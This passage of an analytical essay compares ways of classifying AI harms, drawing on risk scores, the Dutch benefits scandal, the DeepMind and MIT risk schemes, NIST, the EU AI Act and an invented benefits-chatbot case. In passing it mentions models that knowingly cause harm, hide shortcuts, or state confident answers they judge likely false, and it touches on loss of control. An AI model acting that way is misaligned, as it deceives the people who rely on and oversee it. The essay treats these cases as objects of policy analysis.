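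Part of that question can be expressed in numbers. Suppose a court should detain someone only if the expected harm of the crimes this prevents is greater than the harm of detention. If p is the chance of a crime, C the harm it would do and D the harm of detention, the rule is p > D/C. If a month in jail is half as bad as being robbed, the chance of a robbery must be above 50%. If even the riskiest group has only a 10% chance, detaining anyone is wrong, however evenly the tool spreads its errors. These figures are invented, but Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending time in jail. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that even short detention does grave harm, and that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it.

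After Kentucky introduced risk scores, White defendants benefited more than Black ones, though the scores were no more biased than the judges had been. Within any one county, both groups gained about equally, but judges in mostly White rural counties became more lenient in response to the scores than judges in mixed urban counties did. An engineer who tried to fix the disparity by adjusting the formula would have missed this cause.

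Hiring tools are a more complicated case. Journalists found that Retorio, which scores job applicants from videos, gave much higher scores when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Sellers advertise that such tools have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders test whether its tool predicts job performance. Talk of fairness distracts people from the political question of whether applicants should have to perform for a machine at all, and from the technical question of whether the machine works.

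One way to catch the mistake is to imagine that the software does exactly what its owner wants, and ask whether the complaint remains. In 2016 Amazon used data on cost and efficiency to choose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery. An investigation found that a Black resident's chance of living in a chosen neighbourhood was less than half that of a White resident. As far as anyone knows, the software worked as Amazon intended. The complaint is about how much a company should spend to avoid repeating old injustices, which Narayanan thinks is a question for democratic politics. KataGo's losses are different, because a version that did what its developers wanted would not lose to the ring.

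When people don't notice that a choice is political, engineers may end up making it. Narayanan says this happened with organ transplants, where doctors and the public can reasonably disagree about whether to save the most years of life or to consider what each patient deserves. Algorithms favoured saving the most years of life, and medical ethics shifted with little public debate.

One healthcare algorithm predicted costs, and changing its label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group that automatically went forward for extra care. Narayanan therefore goes too far when he writes that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. He lists a few successes himself, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that was biased against women. Repairs of this kind seem to work best where people already agree on what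 the system is for.

### The Dutch benefits scandal

In the 2010s the Netherlands used an automated system to help find fraud in childcare benefits. Narayanan gives it as an example of a wider pattern of governments using automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data and without a chance to appeal. Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

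The data and the scoring were technical matters, and improving them would have spared some families. But officials also applied the benefit rules so strictly that parents who could not account for a small part of their costs might have to repay the entire allowance, and even a perfectly accurate system would have identified those parents.

Suppose such a system wrongly accuses 600 families (the figures here are invented). A better model that halves the errors still leaves 300 families with a ruinous bill. An appeals process that clears nine in ten of the wrongly accused leaves 60 with the old model and 30 with the better one. Appeals help far more families than the better model does, and engineers cannot introduce them without the government's consent.

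Governments often resist providing proper appeals. Narayanan observes that reformers have found these much harder to win than fixes for statistical disparities. Appeals need staff, and offices buy automated systems in large part to save on staff. He also describes a pattern of sellers promising full automation and then, when errors appear, pointing to small print that requires a person to always make the final decision.

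A minister who blames such a scandal on a faulty algorithm can promise a new algorithm and keep the repayment rule. The families would then depend on the new algorithm never making a mistake, and those missing a receipt would still owe the money.

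## Where do risk classifications and laws draw the line?

A minister trying to tell whether a scandal came from the algorithm or from the rules could turn to a published classification of AI risks. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 74 such frameworks. The influential ones mostly sort risks by who acted, what they intended or how far the harm spreads, and much less by the process inside the system that produced the harm.

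### Intent, accountability and scale

In the late 2010s, policy analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives and competition around a technology. A government can address misuse by changing a malicious person's motives or access, and it can try to prevent accidents by making engineers more careful or competent. A structural risk would stay much the same if one person behaved differently, so it calls for new norms and institutions.

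Their main example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

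Zwetsloot and Dafoe are right that better engineers alone would not have removed this danger. But if the brake had responded only to real obstacles, the engineers would have had no reason to turn it off, so the risk was both technical and social. The word "accident" also covers very different failures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe include accidental algorithmic bias, which puts a model that copied its caseworkers' prejudice in the same category as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones.

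Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort harms to whole societies with a series of questions about the people who created the technology.

- Is one identifiable group mainly accountable? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
- Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the result was "bigger than expected".
- Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it was "worse than expected".
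- Did they intend harm? If not, they showed wilful indifference. If they did, it was weaponisation, by either criminals or a state.

The 2010 Flash Crash is classified under diffusion of responsibility because the trading algorithms belonged to many companies. The classification does not depend on the algorithms' speed, which let the crash happen within minutes.

Critch and Russell adapted their method from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure and work back through its possible causes. At each branch, engineers typically ask whether a part of the machine is working, whereas Critch and Russell ask about the creators. They note that sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case, but wouldn't be useful. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or helpful interventions, and a classification by mechanism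 should meet the same standard.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) groups risks by the kind of remedy they need. In misuse, a user directs the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it will. Structural risks arise among several people, organisations or systems, and changing only one of them would not have prevented the harm.

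This comes closer to sorting risks by mechanism, because someone has to examine a model to find out what it "knows". The definition of knowing is very broad and includes an "instinctive" bias learned in training. But misalignment would still cover both a model that learned from stories about AI to threaten people and one that learned to hide its shortcuts because of a misplaced penalty. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas are "not a categorization", since they overlap and leave gaps. They say a mixed case should usually get the remedies for each area involved.

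*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides structural risks into those with antecedent structural causes, those with antecedent AI system causes, and harmful feedback loops. The first two categories are separated by which came first, the structure or the AI system, rather than by whether the cause is social or technical. Programmers' custom of publishing their work is a structural cause that could spread an unsafe model before anyone has tested it. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media are an AI system cause that may have pushed users towards more extreme views. Kilian calls the sorting "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", since each development sets off others. The variation test partly avoids this difficulty, because a company can change its ranking formula and measure the effect without settling whether polarised users or the formula came first.

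Other researchers distrust lists of this kind. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends replacing fixed categories with maps of actors, incentives and feedback loops, which would shift attention away from individual models. It also recommends structural causal models, in which an analyst changes one cause and works out what follows. This resembles the variation test, and applying it to an AI failure requires at least one variable that describes the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) sorts hazards by the organisational errors that past disasters have in common. Its strongest recommendation is to design systems without the hazard, which requires knowing which part of the system creates it.

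### What the 42% measures

Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from the 74 frameworks, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page for the project, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, still gives about the same totals. They had enough information to classify 1,480 of the risks by cause. They attributed 42% to AI systems, 38% to humans and 21% to something else, including interactions and unclear cases. (The total is 101% because of rounding.) Intended and unintended outcomes each made up 35%. The risks arose after deployment in 62% of cases and before it in 13%.

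The 42% figure counts descriptions in frameworks, so a risk that many frameworks mention can count many times, and the figure doesn't measure how much of AI risk is technical. Reports of actual incidents show a different pattern. In one version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, 51% of reported incidents were intentional and only 2% happened before deployment.

The label "AI" also identifies who acted, not why the harm occurred. Under this scheme, the healthcare algorithm that passed over sick Black patients would probably count as an AI cause because it did the ranking, although its bias came almost entirely from records of unequal spending. Compressing the invented city's welfare model could count as a human cause because engineers decided to do it, although the rise in wrongful flags had a technical mechanism.

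Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that attributing each risk to either a human or an AI is a simplification, since many risks come from the two together. They found that existing frameworks rarely explained such interactions. Only 7% of the frameworks covered risks from several AI systems acting together, such as cheating that spreads through a team of agents.

### Standards, assessments and laws

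The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical in nature" and attributes their risks to technical features combined with the way people use and run them. This description does not identify which feature or use an investigator should examine.

The agency's work on bias is more specific. It distinguishes systemic bias, which comes from institutional practices; human bias, which comes from how people judge and decide; and statistical and computational bias, which comes from samples and algorithms. Of the official schemes, this one probably comes closest to separating social from technical causes. But the computational category includes unrepresentative samples, which are often unrepresentative for social reasons, as the city's old investigation files were.

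NIST's framework is voluntary, and the agency is revising it. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, so the treatment of bias may change. According to NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*, an executive order of September 2026 also requires the agency to use the term "super intelligence" in its communications. Neither instruction changes how models fail, which is a modest argument for having some labels that describe the failure itself.

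Security specialists already have labels closer to this. In November 2026 the agency released a draft of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which is open for comment until 18 December. It classifies attacks on AI partly by the type of machine learning and the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and also considers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Engineers can use such a scheme to choose a defence, because an attack that corrupts training data calls for different protection from one hidden in a letter.

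The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions, which include unreliable answers and loss of control, are the obvious category for technical risks not inherited from society, but the category would also include a model that faithfully reproduces a prejudice in its training text. The report is a scientific assessment with no legal force and does not recommend particular policies.

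In the European Union's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, the categories determine who has to do what. The Act sorts systems mainly by use. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on high-risk uses such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and requires chatbot providers to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. The duties for high-risk uses were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits decisions.

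General-purpose models have separate rules, which began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Every provider must document its model, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

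A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Both models would make up birthdays for people who barely appear in their training text. The threshold is a reasonable way to find the most capable models, but it is little help in predicting how they fail.

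A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These are mostly kinds of harm, but an appendix also lists sources of risk for providers to consider, including a model's capabilities and its propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate. A propensity is a pattern of behaviour rather than the process that produces it, but considering propensities at least directs providers' attention to the model.

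### An invented deadline under three schemes

Suppose the invented city is in the EU and puts a chatbot on its benefits page. A widow asks about a rare funeral grant, and the chatbot gives the deadline as 30 June. The real deadline is 31 March, so she applies too late. The model generated a false date because its training text contained little about the grant. The city had also closed the telephone line, where a clerk would have known the answer. This is a mixed risk, and the three schemes treat it differently.

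Under Google DeepMind's scheme it looks like a mistake. Shah and colleagues list four remedies for mistakes: improve the system's capabilities, keep it away from extreme stakes, check its actions with a "shield", and release it in stages. The city could build a simple shield that compares every date in an answer with its official list of deadlines. But suppose the model gave 30 June only a 10% chance of being right and stated it anyway, because its developers' tests rewarded guessing. Shah and colleagues count confident answers that a system knows to be false as misalignment, and it is hard to say whether this guess qualifies. If it does, the remedies are better oversight in training, then monitoring and limits on access. (Their paper is about severe harm to humanity, so they would leave a lost grant out of it under either heading.)

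The obvious way to code this case in the MIT repository is as an unintentional act by an AI after deployment, and it could go under either false information or lack of capability. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators might handle AI-caused risks with technical standards and human-caused ones with training requirements, so the city would look for a technical standard. An official who blamed the closed telephone line would code the cause as human and require staff training. The most accurate code may be "other", because the chatbot and the closure both contributed, but Slattery and colleagues suggest no remedy for that category. The timing label doesn't help much either, because the widow got the wrong date after deployment but the model had lacked the right one since pretraining.

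The AI Act's duties depend on what the chatbot is for. If it only answers questions, the main duty specific to chatbots is to ensure the widow knows she is dealing with a machine, which she may already have known. If the same model decided whether she qualified for the grant, the system would be high-risk, and the rules on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight would cover it once they began to apply. The developer of the underlying model would have to provide documentation in either case. If the model was above the computing threshold, the developer would also have to assess systemic risks, which are much larger in scale than one lost grant. Other laws might still entitle her to compensation from the city.

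Critch and Russell's questions would not cover the widow's case, because it harms only one person. If thousands of cities used the same chatbot and many people lost benefits, the case would probably fall under "worse than expected", assuming the developers had expected a large effect but no substantial risk.

### Matching the test to the cause

A mechanism-based label for the widow's case might be "invents facts that are rare in the training text". With that label, the city would know what to test. Suppose its chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month, and gets 1% of the 9,500 about common benefits wrong and 20% of the 500 about rare benefits. That makes 95 wrong answers about common benefits and 100 about rare ones.

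A city that required 98% accuracy would accept this chatbot, since it answers slightly more than 98% of questions correctly. Someone who knew the mechanism would test rare benefits separately and find that they account for 5% of the questions but just over half of the errors. If the city then sent those 500 questions a month to a clerk who made no mistakes, wrong answers would fall from 195 to 95, and the chatbot would still handle the other 95% of questions.

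The label could also help divide the work. Developers can best measure how often a model guesses when it lacks a fact, and they could report that rate to customers. The city knows which of its benefits are obscure and can keep a phone line for them. A regulator could require new tests of a welfare model on small groups whenever engineers compress it. For a model that reads letters from strangers, the sensible duty is to limit what it can do with a bank account. These failures could all count as unintended malfunctions, but a test for one would probably miss the others.

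By Critch and Russell's standard, then, such a label would be useful, at least where researchers understand the mechanism reasonably well. Where they don't, it could make a guess look like a finding.

### Who would decide, and who would pay

Investigators would often disagree about the mechanism. A city can test whether a shield prevents wrong dates, but it cannot retrain a commercial model to learn why the model produces them. Experts also disagree about mechanisms, and a regulation based on the claim that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA would have needed correcting within months.

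Even simple labels may be hard to apply consistently. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent users would classify new risks in the same way, and "AI, unintentional, post-deployment" is far easier to judge than a claim about what happens inside a network. A mechanism would therefore work better as an additional entry that officials can revise than as the category that determines a legal duty. Officials should also be able to enter more than one mechanism, as Shah and colleagues allow for their four areas, because most of the harmful cases are mixed.

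Labels also affect blame, though readers disagree about what "accident" implies. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online post, Rohin Shah wrote that "accident" sounds to him like an accusation when it concerns a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. "Structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Another commenter took the post to mean that disasters caused by negligence aren't accidents, which implies that the word excuses people.

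Developers could exploit this ambiguity when risks are classified by mechanism. If officials called the widow's case technical, the developer could say every language model has this limitation. If they called it social, the developer could point to the closed telephone line and the public websites that never mentioned the grant. The city can also excuse itself by describing the chatbot as a defective product that it merely bought.

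Lawmakers could limit such arguments by deciding in advance who must compensate people like the widow, whatever the cause. She would then receive her grant without having to prove why the chatbot said June. Investigators would use the mechanism behind the error to choose tests and repairs, and perhaps to decide what the city and the developer owe each other.
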